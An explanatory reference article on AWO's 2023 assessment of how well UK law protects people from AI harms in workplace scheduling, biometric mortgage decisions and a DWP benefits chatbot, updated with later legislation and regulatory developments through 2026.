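# "Effective protection against AI harms": how AWO tested UK law in 2023 and what it found

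## What was AWO asked to find out, and how did it test the law?

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent UK research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society, commissioned the law firm AWO to assess how well UK law would protect people against AI harms. An AI harm is damage to a person from the use of an AI system, such as lost income, discrimination, or wrong advice that someone acts on. AWO imagined AI being used in a workplace, a mortgage application and a benefits service. In each case, it asked whether the law would prevent the harm and, if not, whether the person affected could get redress, such as compensation, a correction or a new decision. It found that protection was uneven and often hard to use.

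The commission followed the government's March 2023 policy paper on AI regulation and its revised data protection bill of the same month. The Ada Lovelace Institute published AWO's findings that July in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a report by Matt Davies with contributions from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve. The Institute credits the analysis to the firm and names no individual lawyer. Its report quotes a little of AWO's reasoning and reproduces the summary table from a then-forthcoming AWO document. The ratings and reasons discussed below come from that table. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at AWO, comments on the analysis in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

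The Ada Lovelace Institute also had evidence from two roundtables, a national survey of public attitudes, and three research papers that the government's Office for AI had commissioned. In a shorter briefing of 18 July 2023, the Institute cited the legal analysis as its reason for asking ministers to rethink parts of the data bill and to review people's existing rights.

The Institute calls the analysis independent, but AWO was already active in the debate over the data bill, and the Institute wanted the bill changed. Computer Weekly describes AWO as a "data rights agency". The firm sent a representative to the Institute's roundtables, and the timetable on Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, lists both organisations as witnesses on the bill on 10 May 2023. These links don't make the legal reasoning wrong, but the ratings are one specialist firm's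 judgement, so the reasons behind each rating deserve more attention than the rating itself.

### The policy under test

The policy paper was the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which the science and technology secretary presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It was a white paper, a document that sets out a government's plans but does not change the law. It proposed no AI statute and no AI regulator, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted two days later in *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023). Ministers thought early legislation would risk stifling innovation.

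They offered five principles instead: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators were to apply these within their own fields. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, would interpret them for banks and lenders. "Central functions" inside government would monitor for risks across the economy and help regulators coordinate.

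The principles had no statutory force at first, so regulators had no legal obligation to take them into account. The government said it would consider introducing a duty to "have regard" to them. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, it also acknowledged some regulators' warning that they might lack the legal basis to consider the principles at all.

Testing existing law was a fair test of the new policy because nobody can sue over a breach of a non-statutory principle. If a lender's software treats an applicant unfairly, the applicant needs a right under an existing statute or rule, and the regulator needs an existing power to act. In its consultation on the white paper, the government asked whether current routes to redress for AI harms were adequate, which is close to the question the Institute put to AWO.

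Finance and pharmaceuticals have dedicated, well-funded regulators with strong powers, but recruitment, most other areas of working life, benefits administration and retail do not. In those areas, the Institute's report explains, protection depends on laws that apply across the whole economy. Two regulators with very wide remits oversee these laws: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) for discrimination.

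### Three scenarios and five questions

The Institute set the scenarios, and they fall on both sides of that divide:

- An employer uses an AI system to manage workers' shifts.
- An AI system analyses biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as the face or voice, as part of a mortgage application.
- The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives benefits applicants advice through a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

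AWO had to describe the safeguards a person in each scenario would have if the government had carried out the white paper's proposals and Parliament had passed the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (the 2023 Data Bill) as it then stood.

The assumption about the white paper changed little, since guidance to regulators gives individuals no new rights. The assumption about the Bill mattered more because the Bill, which the Institute described as deregulatory, would have widened the grounds on which organisations could use personal data, cut some of their duties to assess risk, and relaxed the rule on automated decisions.

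It also makes the results harder to interpret. AWO's table rates each question in each scenario only under the law as the Bill would have left it, not as it stood in July 2023, so the table cannot show how much protection the Bill would have removed. Yet the Institute's second recommendation cites the analysis as a finding about "existing legislation". Much of the reasoning does apply to the law as it stood, because it concerns statutes that the Bill left alone or regulators whose resources the Bill did not change, but readers have to work that out themselves.

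For each scenario AWO then answered five questions, in the order below.

| Question | What a good answer would mean | Rating words AWO used |
|---|---|---|
| Must the decision-maker consider legal requirements in advance? | The organisation has to deal with the risk before it switches the system on | Low, limited, medium |
| Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm by enforcing those requirements? | Someone with power checks, and acts in time | Very unlikely, unlikely, medium |
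| Could the individual find out about the harm and gather evidence of it? | The person knows that an AI system was involved and can show what it did | Poor, low/medium |
| Does the individual have a legal right to redress? | A statute, rule or scheme covers this kind of damage | Medium, good |
| Can individuals enforce that right in practice? | The route is affordable and open to an ordinary person | Impractical, practical |

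AWO's table rates each scenario in words, without numbers, weights or a total. The words change from row to row and the table has no key, so it is unclear whether "limited" is better than "low" for prior legal duties. Practical enforcement gets only a yes or a no, so the table doesn't show any difference in cost or delay between two routes that AWO calls practical. Two cells marked "medium" for the right to redress rest on quite different sets of rights. Turning the ratings into scores and adding them up would suggest more precision than AWO offered.

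The questions also call for different kinds of judgement. A lawyer can look up whether a duty or a right exists and argue the point from the text of the law. Judging whether a regulator would step in, or whether a worker could prove what a piece of software did, requires predicting how institutions and people will behave. AWO based its predictions on the regulators' powers, budgets and past conduct, but the scenarios are hypothetical, so the predictions can't be checked against real outcomes.

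The order of the questions matters because they build on one another. Prior duties and regulatory enforcement make up *ex ante* protection, which stops a harm before it happens. A duty that no regulator enforces depends on the goodwill of the organisation that owes it. Where prevention fails, the person needs *ex post* protection, a remedy after the event. To get a remedy, the person must discover the harm, be able to prove it and be able to afford to seek redress, and the law must recognise the harm.

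Suppose, to use invented figures, that the law gives everyone harmed by an AI system a right to compensation, but only one in ten of them can find out and prove what happened, and only one in five of those can afford to sue. Then only one in fifty of the people harmed can get compensation. Cheaper courts or better access to evidence would raise that share, but making the right more generous would barely change it.

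Lawrence-Archer gave Computer Weekly much the same requirements: rules, regulators strong enough to apply them, and "realistic avenues" for people to pursue legal claims. His list leaves out discovery and proof, which is a separate requirement in the table. Including it seems right for AI, because people know when a manager insults them but may never find out that a model ranked them slightly lower than a colleague.

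A strong answer to one of the five questions can make up for a weak answer to another, so the answers have to be read together for each scenario. An ombudsman, an independent body that settles complaints without a court case, can demand documents from a firm, so a good complaints route can partly make up for a complainant's lack of evidence. A regulator can act on a harm that no victim has noticed. Strong prevention also makes redress less important, since fewer people need it.

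### The cross-cutting law

AWO's table draws on two statutes that apply across the whole economy. The UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, appears in all three scenarios. It governs the use of information about identifiable people and binds employers, lenders and government departments. The Equality Act 2010 appears in the employment and mortgage scenarios.

Its transparency rules affect discovery and proof. An organisation must tell people what it does with their data and give them a copy on request. If it makes a serious decision entirely by automated means, it must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. This falls short of a personal explanation, because a general account of how a scoring system works may not tell a rejected applicant why they were rejected. AWO points out that the rules do not require an organisation to explain an automated decision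 at the point where the person encounters it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted people to have a right to the logic of the specific decision about them, even if the decision was only partly automated.

Article 82 of the UK GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the law. The ICO can investigate a complaint free of charge, but it cannot award damages. If the organisation will not pay, the person has to bring a civil claim.

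Article 22 is the provision most directly relevant to AI. As it stood in 2023, it barred an organisation from making a decision about someone by automated processing alone if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allowed exceptions where the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation generally had to let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the result. Because Article 22 covered only decisions made by automated processing alone, it did not apply if a member of staff gave real consideration to the software's recommendation before deciding, however much weight they gave it.

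The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination linked to nine protected characteristics, including race, sex, disability and age. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination, which will often be more relevant to AI, occurs when an organisation applies the same rule to everybody, the rule puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. A model that is not given an applicant's sex can still discriminate indirectly if it relies on something correlated with sex, such as gaps in employment. Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the organisation has to show that there was none. Those facts may be hard to get when the system is opaque, because they usually come from comparing how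 the system treated the claimant and other people.

Both statutes also impose duties in advance. Under the UK GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks, before it starts high-risk processing of personal data. Public bodies, including the DWP, must consider equality when they carry out their functions.

Many AI harms fall outside both statutes. If an AI system handles data properly and harms everyone equally, the people affected may have no claim under either one.

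### What became of the 2023 Data Bill

AWO had to assume that the Bill would become law, but it never did. It was still before the House of Lords when the government called the July 2024 general election, and unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves. The next government introduced its own bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026), but many of its reforms needed further regulations to take effect. Ministers made the relevant regulations, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), on 29 January 2026, and the main data protection changes came into force under them on 5 February. Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a law firm's section-by-section table, gives the same date for section 80, which deals with automated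 decision-making.

Section 80 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, and reversed the rule. An organisation may now make significant decisions by automated means alone if it provides safeguards. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, it must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes this as a move to permission with safeguards. The stricter approach still applies to special category data, sensitive information that includes health, ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone.

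Before February 2026, a lender that wanted software to reject applicants on ordinary financial data had to fit within one of the three exceptions. Now it can usually go ahead, and the applicant has to object afterwards. Protection has moved from the start of AWO's chain towards the end, where it depends on people noticing a problem, understanding it and pursuing a complaint, although the duty to inform them about the decision should help them notice. Birtwistle, who had contributed to the Institute's 2023 report, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act made it easier to make automated decisions without people's consent (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

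AWO's assumption about automated decisions came close to the law that now applies, although that law came through the 2025 Act rather than the 2023 Bill. Its assumption about impact assessments was too pessimistic, because the Act left out the Bill's changes to them and the duty to carry them out remains. The Act did keep two parts of the Bill that favour individuals. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports wider enforcement powers for the ICO and, from 19 June 2026, a statutory regime for handling data protection complaints. Organisations must acknowledge and answer complaints under this regime, which gives people a free first step before going to the regulator or a court, but anyone who wants compensation from an unwilling organisation still has to sue.

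## Could a worker managed by an AI shift system prevent or remedy harm?

In AWO's first scenario, an employer uses an AI system to manage shifts. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the scenario in one line and doesn't specify an industry, product or worker. AWO's reasons in the summary table give some idea of the harms it considered. AWO distinguishes harms covered by data protection, discrimination or dismissal law from worse "general working conditions", which those laws don't cover. It rated the prior legal duties as limited, prevention by a regulator as unlikely, the worker's ability to discover and prove harm as low to medium, the right to redress as medium, and enforcement as impractical, a rating it gave in no other scenario.

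### Duties in advance, and who enforces them

AWO rated protection "limited" because the UK GDPR and the Equality Act impose some requirements but do not address every harm in the scenario or fundamentally stop the employer from using the tool. The ICO's *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools* says employers must regularly check that such systems work as intended, as well as inform workers and assess high-risk processing. In its example, an employer cuts someone's pay because an automated system has identified poor performance. Without proper human oversight, that breached Article 22. Under the rules in force since February 2026, data protection law could permit the same decision if the employer provided the required safeguards.

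These duties govern how an employer handles data and reaches decisions, but they set no standard for the resulting rota. An employer can complete a careful impact assessment, explain the software to everyone and still give people different hours every week at two days' notice. The Equality Act makes an employer liable for a discriminatory rota, but it does not oblige a private company to test the software for bias before using it. The Working Time Regulations 1998, which AWO's table leaves out, regulate rotas directly by requiring rest between shifts and capping average weekly hours unless the worker opts out. But these rules protect people from overwork, and a worker whom the software ranks low is more likely to get too few hours.

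AWO thought a regulator was unlikely to step in because responsibility would fall to the ICO and the EHRC, which have limited information, powers and resources. Lawrence-Archer argued in PoliticsHome's *Government Warned Against Allowing Big Tech Firms To "Dictate" AI Policy* that, without a dedicated employment regulator, workers have no one to tell them that their employer has broken the law. In his view, "something merely being technically unlawful" does not protect them.

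The government has since set up the Fair Work Agency, a labour-market enforcement body. Employment Hero's *Employment Rights Act Timeline* lists it among the changes of April 2026. The employers' organisation Make UK expects the agency to enforce minimum wage rights from April 2027 and holiday rights from then at the earliest. Neither power would let it question how software allocates hours.

The ICO has also become more active, at least on hiring. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making recruitment decisions by automated means alone without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The law firm Kingsley Napley reports that the ICO intends to write to organisations likely to be using such systems and take enforcement action where employers fail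 to respect candidates' rights. This is some evidence against "unlikely", since the ICO approached employers without waiting for a complaint. But it looked at recruitment, not shift management. Its finding is a bad sign for shift management too, because employers who do not realise that their software is making the decisions will not offer the safeguards that such decisions require.

### Finding out and proving it

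AWO raised its rating for discovery and proof to "low/medium" because the Employment Rights Act 1996 entitles workers to an itemised pay statement. If pay varies with the time worked, the statement must show the number of hours. A worker can therefore compare six months of payslips and prove from the employer's own documents that their hours fell.

A worker's payslips do not show whether they got fewer shifts because of a quiet season, a manager's dislike or a score in the scheduling software. The worker can ask for a copy of their personal data, which may include the score. That right does not extend to colleagues' data, which the worker would often need for a discrimination claim.

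Trade unions can fill some of this gap. The TUC (2023), the federation of British unions, pointed to existing laws that entitle union and safety representatives to certain information from employers. It also wanted employers to disclose high-risk uses of AI in the written statement of terms that the 1996 Act requires, and to keep an up-to-date register of those uses. A worker would then know from the start that software was making decisions about them, which they might otherwise not discover, but they would still have to find out what it had decided and on what basis.

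### Who can claim, and where

Whether someone has a claim depends heavily on employment status. An employee works under a contract of employment. A "worker", in the legal sense, does the work personally under a looser arrangement and has fewer rights. Someone genuinely self-employed has fewer still. People on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, may be employees or workers (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Zero hours contracts*, 2026).

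| Claim | Who can bring it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of data protection law | Anyone whose personal data the employer misused, whatever their status | Civil courts |
| Discrimination at work | Employees, workers and some contractors, if the treatment relates to a protected characteristic | Employment Tribunal |
| Missing pay statement or unpaid wages | Employees and workers | Employment Tribunal |
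| Unfair dismissal | Employees only, in most cases after two years' service (six months from January 2027) | Employment Tribunal |
| Fewer or worse shifts, with none of the above | No general statutory claim | None |

Claims are split between courts because the Employment Tribunal can hear only the claims that legislation assigns to it. The Equality Act assigns it claims of discrimination at work, and the 1996 Act assigns it claims of unfair dismissal. Data protection legislation sends compensation claims to the ordinary civil courts, even when the defendant is the claimant's employer. A worker with both kinds of complaint may have to bring two cases.

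Starting a tribunal claim is free, and the loser does not normally pay the winner's legal costs. A civil claimant pays a court fee and, outside the small claims procedure, risks having to pay the other side's legal costs. But participants in an Ada Lovelace Institute workshop described both courts and tribunals as underfunded, with backlogs that put redress beyond many people's reach.

Even so, "impractical" seems too harsh for a worker with a good discrimination claim. AWO gave this rating because data claims need a civil action, tribunal claims depend on a protected characteristic or employment status, and the tribunal offers nothing for diminished working conditions. Only the first reason is about how hard it is to enforce a right. The other two are about who has a right at all, and AWO had already counted the missing remedy for working conditions when it rated the right to redress as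 "medium", so the low rating for enforcement partly repeats the earlier one.

The scheduling software may even affect a person's employment status. Mishcon de Reya reports a concern that employers could use it to give people just enough shifts to keep them, or to schedule them so that they are less likely to qualify as employees. A person managed this way would lose both hours and the ability to claim unfair dismissal.

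### Two workers who lose the same hours

The following example is this reference's own, not AWO's. Helen and Marcus work in the same warehouse on zero-hours contracts and have worker status. Both usually get 30 hours a week at £13 an hour. The employer installs an AI system that ranks staff and offers shifts to the highest-ranked first, and their hours each fall to 22 a week. After twelve weeks, each has lost 96 hours of work and £1,248 in pay.

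Helen's score has dropped because the system favours people who accept evening shifts, and she looks after her children in the evenings. Marcus's score has dropped because the system also favours people who open a shift offer within seconds, and his phone delivers notifications late. His score is arbitrary in that it has nothing to do with how well he works.

The employer owes both of them the same data protection duties in advance. A good impact assessment might catch either problem, but the employer has a stronger reason to look for Helen's, because a discriminatory rota could cost it money in a tribunal. The Equality Act gives it no reason to check whether response time is a sensible measure. Regulators are unlikely to hear of either case.

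Helen and Marcus can both use their payslips to prove the same loss. Helen also has to identify the preference for evening shifts and show that it puts women at a particular disadvantage. In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that tribunals should accept as a known fact that women bear more of the burden of childcare, which helps her show the disadvantage. Marcus has to find out that the score exists and what goes into it, without similar help from case law.

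Helen has a recognisable claim for indirect sex discrimination. The law firm Shoosmiths gives a similar example in *Unintended consequences of artificial intelligence in employment*, in which a system keeps assigning late shifts to mothers with childcare responsibilities. Helen's employer can defend itself by showing that the ranking is a proportionate way to cover the evenings. If that defence fails, a tribunal can award her compensation for lost earnings and injury to feelings.

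Marcus has no protected characteristic to rely on. He can't easily call the data inaccurate, because he did open the offers late. He might argue that the processing was unfair, or that the automated decision was significant because he lost more than a quarter of his income, and that the employer failed to provide the required safeguards. If he wins a human review, a manager may still keep the ranking. He could conceivably bring a contract claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015) that an employer must not use a contractual discretion irrationally. But that argument is weak when the contract promises no work. To get compensation under data protection law, he would have to sue in the civil courts over £1,248 and show that a breach caused the loss.

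If Marcus were an employee with enough service and his employer sacked him because of his score, a tribunal would ask whether the employer had acted reasonably. No court or tribunal has a general power to ask that if the same score only reduces his hours.

### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changes

The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law on 18 December 2025, according to Legal Choices' *Implementation timetable for the Employment Rights Act 2025*, and the government is bringing it into force in stages. It addresses the working conditions that AWO found unprotected. Brightmine's *Reform of zero hours contracts* lists four new rights for people on zero-hours or low-hours contracts: a guarantee of the hours they regularly work, reasonable notice of shifts, reasonable notice of changes and cancellations, and payment when the employer cancels, moves or shortens a shift at short notice.

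None of the four is in force. The government consulted on the details from 2 June to 25 August 2026, but regulations must still set the main terms, including what notice is "reasonable", how short "short notice" is and how much the employer must pay, as SHMA's *Zero hours, low hours and casual workers* explains. Ministers had planned to start in 2027, but the Work Foundation's *Still in limbo*, published on 4 December 2026, reports that the official timetable now leaves the date to be confirmed. Until then, giving ample notice and avoiding last-minute cancellations are only best practice under government guidance.

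Payment for cancelled shifts would improve on the position AWO described, because the worker would not need to show why the software cancelled the shift. If the warehouse system had offered Helen and Marcus those eight hours and withdrawn them the evening before, both could claim, assuming the regulations covered them and treated that as short notice. But in the example the system never offered them the hours, so they would have no cancelled shift to claim for.

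Guaranteed hours might help more, because the employer would have to offer a contract reflecting the hours someone regularly worked over a reference period. If that period fell before the new system arrived, Helen and Marcus could each secure close to 30 hours. If it fell afterwards, the offer would reflect the 22 hours that resulted from the software's ranking.

From January 2027, employees will qualify for protection against unfair dismissal after six months instead of two years, and the law firm Stephens Scown notes that the cap on compensatory awards will also be removed. These changes strengthen the protection AWO rated "medium" for employees who lose their jobs because of their scores. They don't help people with only worker status, or anyone still employed but given fewer hours. The Act also extends the time limit for tribunal claims to six months. Employment Hero's timeline placed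 that change in October 2026. The limit for most claims had been three months, which is short when the evidence is a pattern that emerges over many payslips.

The Act's restrictions on "fire and rehire", the practice of dismissing employees who refuse new terms, could also affect rotas. The government consulted on how these should apply to shift patterns, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the outcome in *Make Work Pay* (October 2026). But an employer needs new terms only if the contract fixes the shifts. Under a flexible contract, software that allocates work can change when someone works without changing the terms.

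### Algorithmic management in 2026

Researchers call the use of software to allocate, monitor and assess work "algorithmic management". The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a June policy brief based on work led by the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, concludes that existing workplace rules leave the harms of algorithmic management "largely unaddressed" and offers eight options for regulation. This is close to AWO's view, and the brief could draw on three more years of law. Like AWO's work, it examines legal rules for gaps, so it cannot show how many workers those gaps affect. The TUC (2026) told a government call for evidence in July that opaque algorithmic management put fairness, privacy and employment rights at risk. The TUC campaigns for new law, however, so its criticism of the present law is to be expected.

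Evidence from workers is more limited but more concrete. The Work Foundation and the TUC asked nine people on zero-hours contracts to keep diaries for a week. Joe, a hospitality agency worker, averaged 45 hours a week and spent his breaks watching an app for future shifts. In the diary week, he had two shifts cancelled and a third cut short, which lost him money. Five of the nine felt pressure to accept shifts to get more later. The study does not establish that AI caused any of this, and nine diaries are too few to show how common it is. But a record 1.25 million people in the UK had a zero-hours contract as their main job in the third quarter of 2026. For now, they have no statutory right to payment just because an employer cancels a shift at short notice.

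Proposals to close the gap tend to help Helen more than Marcus. The TUC's model AI and employment Bill, which the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters drafted, would make AI discrimination easier to prove, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *AI and employment*. It would also require a workplace assessment of risks to health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights. However, a system that ranks workers by how fast their phones deliver notifications could pass all four parts of that assessment.

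## Would a mortgage applicant or a benefits claimant be better protected?

AWO rated enforcement as practical in both of its other scenarios, unlike the shift worker's. An applicant harmed by a lender's AI system and a claimant misled by a DWP chatbot can each complain free of charge to someone outside the organisation responsible. The mortgage applicant is still much better protected, because the FCA supervises lenders closely and the Financial Ombudsman Service can order them to pay compensation. The Ada Lovelace Institute published these ratings:

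| Question | Biometric mortgage assessment | DWP chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prior legal duties | Medium | Low |
| Prevention by a regulator | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Discovery and proof | Poor | Poor |
| Right to redress | Good | Medium |
| Practical enforcement | Practical | Practical |

### What might stop a lender from using the system

AWO thought data protection law, the Equality Act and the FCA's rules might together prevent a lender from using the biometric system as described. It did not suggest that the law might prevent the use of the shift system or the chatbot.

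The UK GDPR restricts emotion analysis less than it appears to. Its stricter rules for special category data cover biometric data only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. A lender does that when it matches an applicant's face to a passport photo. A lender that analyses the applicant's voice for signs of stress may not be identifying anyone, so the stricter rules may not apply unless the analysis reveals other sensitive information, such as a health condition. The ICO warned organisations in October 2022 that emotion-analysis technology was immature and could discriminate, but did not ban it.

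The FCA's rules go further. AWO's table doesn't name the relevant ones, but two stand out. Mortgage lenders must use evidence of income and spending to check that an applicant can afford the loan, and a stressed voice is not evidence of either. The Consumer Duty, which took effect the month the Institute published its report, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A lender would struggle to meet this duty without checking that its voice analysis worked and did not disadvantage some groups of customers.

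The FCA has chosen to apply general rules like these to AI instead of writing special ones. In December 2025 it said the existing rules could already manage the risks of AI in mortgage advice, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025). The following July, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) considered AI systems that carry out transactions for people. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the Consumer Duty will still stay unchanged.

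Firms found it hard to work out how the general rules applied to new uses of AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 by publishing examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples should help a lender predict how the FCA will react, but they add no duties.

### A regulator that can look for itself

AWO rated the prospect of prevention "medium" because the FCA concentrates on one sector and has strong enforcement powers. It can demand information from lenders, fine them or restrict their business without waiting for a customer to complain. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA is about to act on AI failings it detected at more than 200 financial companies. So the FCA looks for problems itself, which the ICO and EHRC have fewer resources to do. But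 these firms were already using AI when the FCA detected the failings, so "medium" still seems right.

AWO also mentions super-complaints. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, certain consumer bodies, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, can complain to the FCA that a feature of a financial market is significantly damaging consumers' interests. The FCA must publish a response within 90 days. Which? made a super-complaint about home and travel insurance in September 2025.

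A consumer body can bring a super-complaint without finding a victim who can prove their own case. With the right data, it could compare the offers that many applicants received and show, for example, that people with certain accents paid more. But a super-complaint leads to action by the regulator, not compensation for the people who paid too much, and nobody can bring one to the ICO.

### A free remedy for a harm nobody notices

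Suppose a lender uses software to detect stress in applicants' voices, and it marks down a man with a stammer. The lender offers him a £200,000 mortgage over 25 years at 5.4% interest instead of 4.9%. This costs him about £59 a month, or £1,400 over a two-year deal, and may be disability discrimination. But he got his mortgage, thinks the lender recorded him to check his identity, and never saw the cheaper offer, so he sees no reason to complain.

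This is why AWO rated discovery and proof "poor" even after allowing for the UK GDPR's transparency rights. The borrower could ask for a copy of his data, but he would have to suspect something first, and he could not tell from a stress score of 0.7 how it had affected his rate. A mortgage broker might notice sooner, because a broker who sends many clients to the same lender can see who gets poor offers. A Treasury minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that most mortgages go through a broker (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

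The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although around three-quarters of UK firms were using it. AI may rarely harm customers, or people may complain about a refusal or a high rate without knowing that AI played a part. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that customers are safe.

If the man with the stammer does find out, he has a good way to seek redress. He first complains to the lender, which normally has eight weeks to reply. He can then go to the ombudsman, who can require the lender to hand over information, so he doesn't have to work out how the software operates. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, taking the law and the FCA's rules into account. If he accepts the final decision, the lender has to comply. The ombudsman is particularly useful for breaches of the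 Consumer Duty, because the FCA chose not to let individuals sue over them.

AWO's published table rates this route "practical" because the ombudsman provides free resolution "with need for legal representation". "With" is almost certainly a misprint for "without", because needing a lawyer would undermine the rating. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6097110*, a decision about Bank of Scotland, the ombudsman described the service as free, informal and intended to spare consumers legal costs. The ombudsman thought it unfair that the bank had planned to charge a customer for the legal advice it took on her complaint. Some people still hire a representative, who may take up to 30% of any award.

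Once a complaint is under way, the ombudsman can obtain the score, but a lender that bought the software from another company may be unable to explain it. The Financial Ombudsman Service asked the FCA to make clear that firms should explain to both the ombudsman and the customer how AI contributed to an outcome. Ombudsmen also usually leave the decision to lend to the lender, so a rejected applicant who wins may get a fair reassessment or compensation, but not the mortgage.

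A borrower might also complain that the lender hid its use of AI. *Mortgage Lenders Beware*, an article from the barristers' chambers 42BR, considers a lender that uses an undisclosed AI system to calculate the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The chambers argues, without presenting this as settled law, that failing to disclose the system might breach the FCA's principles or amount to misrepresentation because the figure affects the mortgage terms.

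The ombudsman may lose some of its freedom to decide what is fair. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that the ombudsman should have to find in a firm's favour if the firm had complied with the relevant FCA rules. The FCA and the ombudsman have since consulted on detailed changes, including ways to make outcomes more predictable, in a paper that RegAlert reproduces. The Treasury's proposal would make it more important for the FCA to say precisely what its general rules require when firms use AI.

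The FCA can also help people who never complain. For years, many car finance customers didn't know that dealers could raise their interest rate to earn more commission. The FCA banned the practice in 2021 and in October 2025 proposed a compensation scheme covering loans as far back as 2007. It could respond to a hidden biometric penalty in the same way, though some borrowers would have repaid their loans long before they received any money.

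### Few rules for a government chatbot

AWO rated the DWP's prior duties "low" because the UK GDPR probably does not prohibit the chatbot, and because official guidance on AI is non-binding and nobody monitors whether departments follow it. The UK Government has since published an AI Playbook for its departments, and the DWP has a security policy that sets rules for staff and suppliers who use AI. These may well make officials more careful, but a claimant can't get compensation just by showing that officials ignored them.

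Data protection law is also poorly suited to this harm. If a chatbot says that nobody who works more than 16 hours a week can claim Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, it has misstated the rules without necessarily recording anything false about the person asking. The ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it has the powers it needs to tackle AI harms "to the extent that those harms relate to the processing of personal data". A wrong general answer may fall outside that description.

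AWO's reasons leave out the public sector equality duty, which requires the DWP to consider equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The DWP would therefore have to consider, for instance, whether its chatbot gave worse answers to people with learning disabilities. This makes a rating of "low" slightly too harsh, but the duty doesn't help a claimant if the chatbot misleads everyone equally.

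AWO thought prevention "very unlikely" because it depended solely on the ICO, which takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. This overstates the dependence, since the EHRC can enforce the equality duty, but AWO had good reason to doubt the ICO. In June 2022 the ICO began a trial of relying more on reprimands (formal published criticisms) and fining public bodies only in the most serious cases. It reasoned that a fine takes money from the people who use the service. After the trial it decided to keep the approach.

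That reasoning has some force, since a fine on the DWP moves public money from one part of government to another. But it leaves a department with less to fear than a bank. *DUA Bill*, by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, backed an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones to stop the ICO relying too heavily on reprimands, but Parliament did not adopt it.

### What a claimant can find out

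*Good decision making*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, points out that claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any benefit decision they can appeal. They have no such right to an explanation of advice. *Automated welfare embraces generative AI*, a critical commentary on the DWP's plans, asks whether claimants could find out what an AI system had generated, or would even know that a decision was based on flawed information.

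A chatbot has one advantage over a telephone call, which is that it produces text someone can keep. The government already runs one, GOV.UK Chat, through the GOV.UK app. Its operators analyse stored questions and answers to check quality, according to DSIT's transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*. If the DWP kept similar records and could link them to individuals, a claimant could ask for a copy of the conversation. Otherwise, the claimant would need to have taken a screenshot before knowing the answer was wrong.

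The DWP chatbot is no longer purely hypothetical. The department's permanent secretary, Sir Peter Schofield, has told MPs it is exploring chatbot-style assistants for Universal Credit claimants, according to Briefly's *DWP proposes AI chatbots to replace welfare advisors*. The DWP had earlier set up a "Lighthouse Programme" to test generative AI in a controlled setting.

The DWP's record on disclosure supports AWO's "poor" rating, although most of the evidence concerns fraud detection, not advice. *Artificial intelligence and automated decision making in public bodies* (2024), a set of training slides by barristers at Garden Court Chambers, lists concerns about the department that include difficulty obtaining evidence and a poor record on freedom of information requests.

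For example, claimants could not have learned from their own files about disparities in a fraud model that assesses people who ask for an advance on their first Universal Credit payment. The department's annual report said that a fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns" but did not publish the results, an omission Public Law Project criticised in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a later analysis, released under freedom of information law, had found statistically significant disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality.

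### Wrong advice is not a wrong decision

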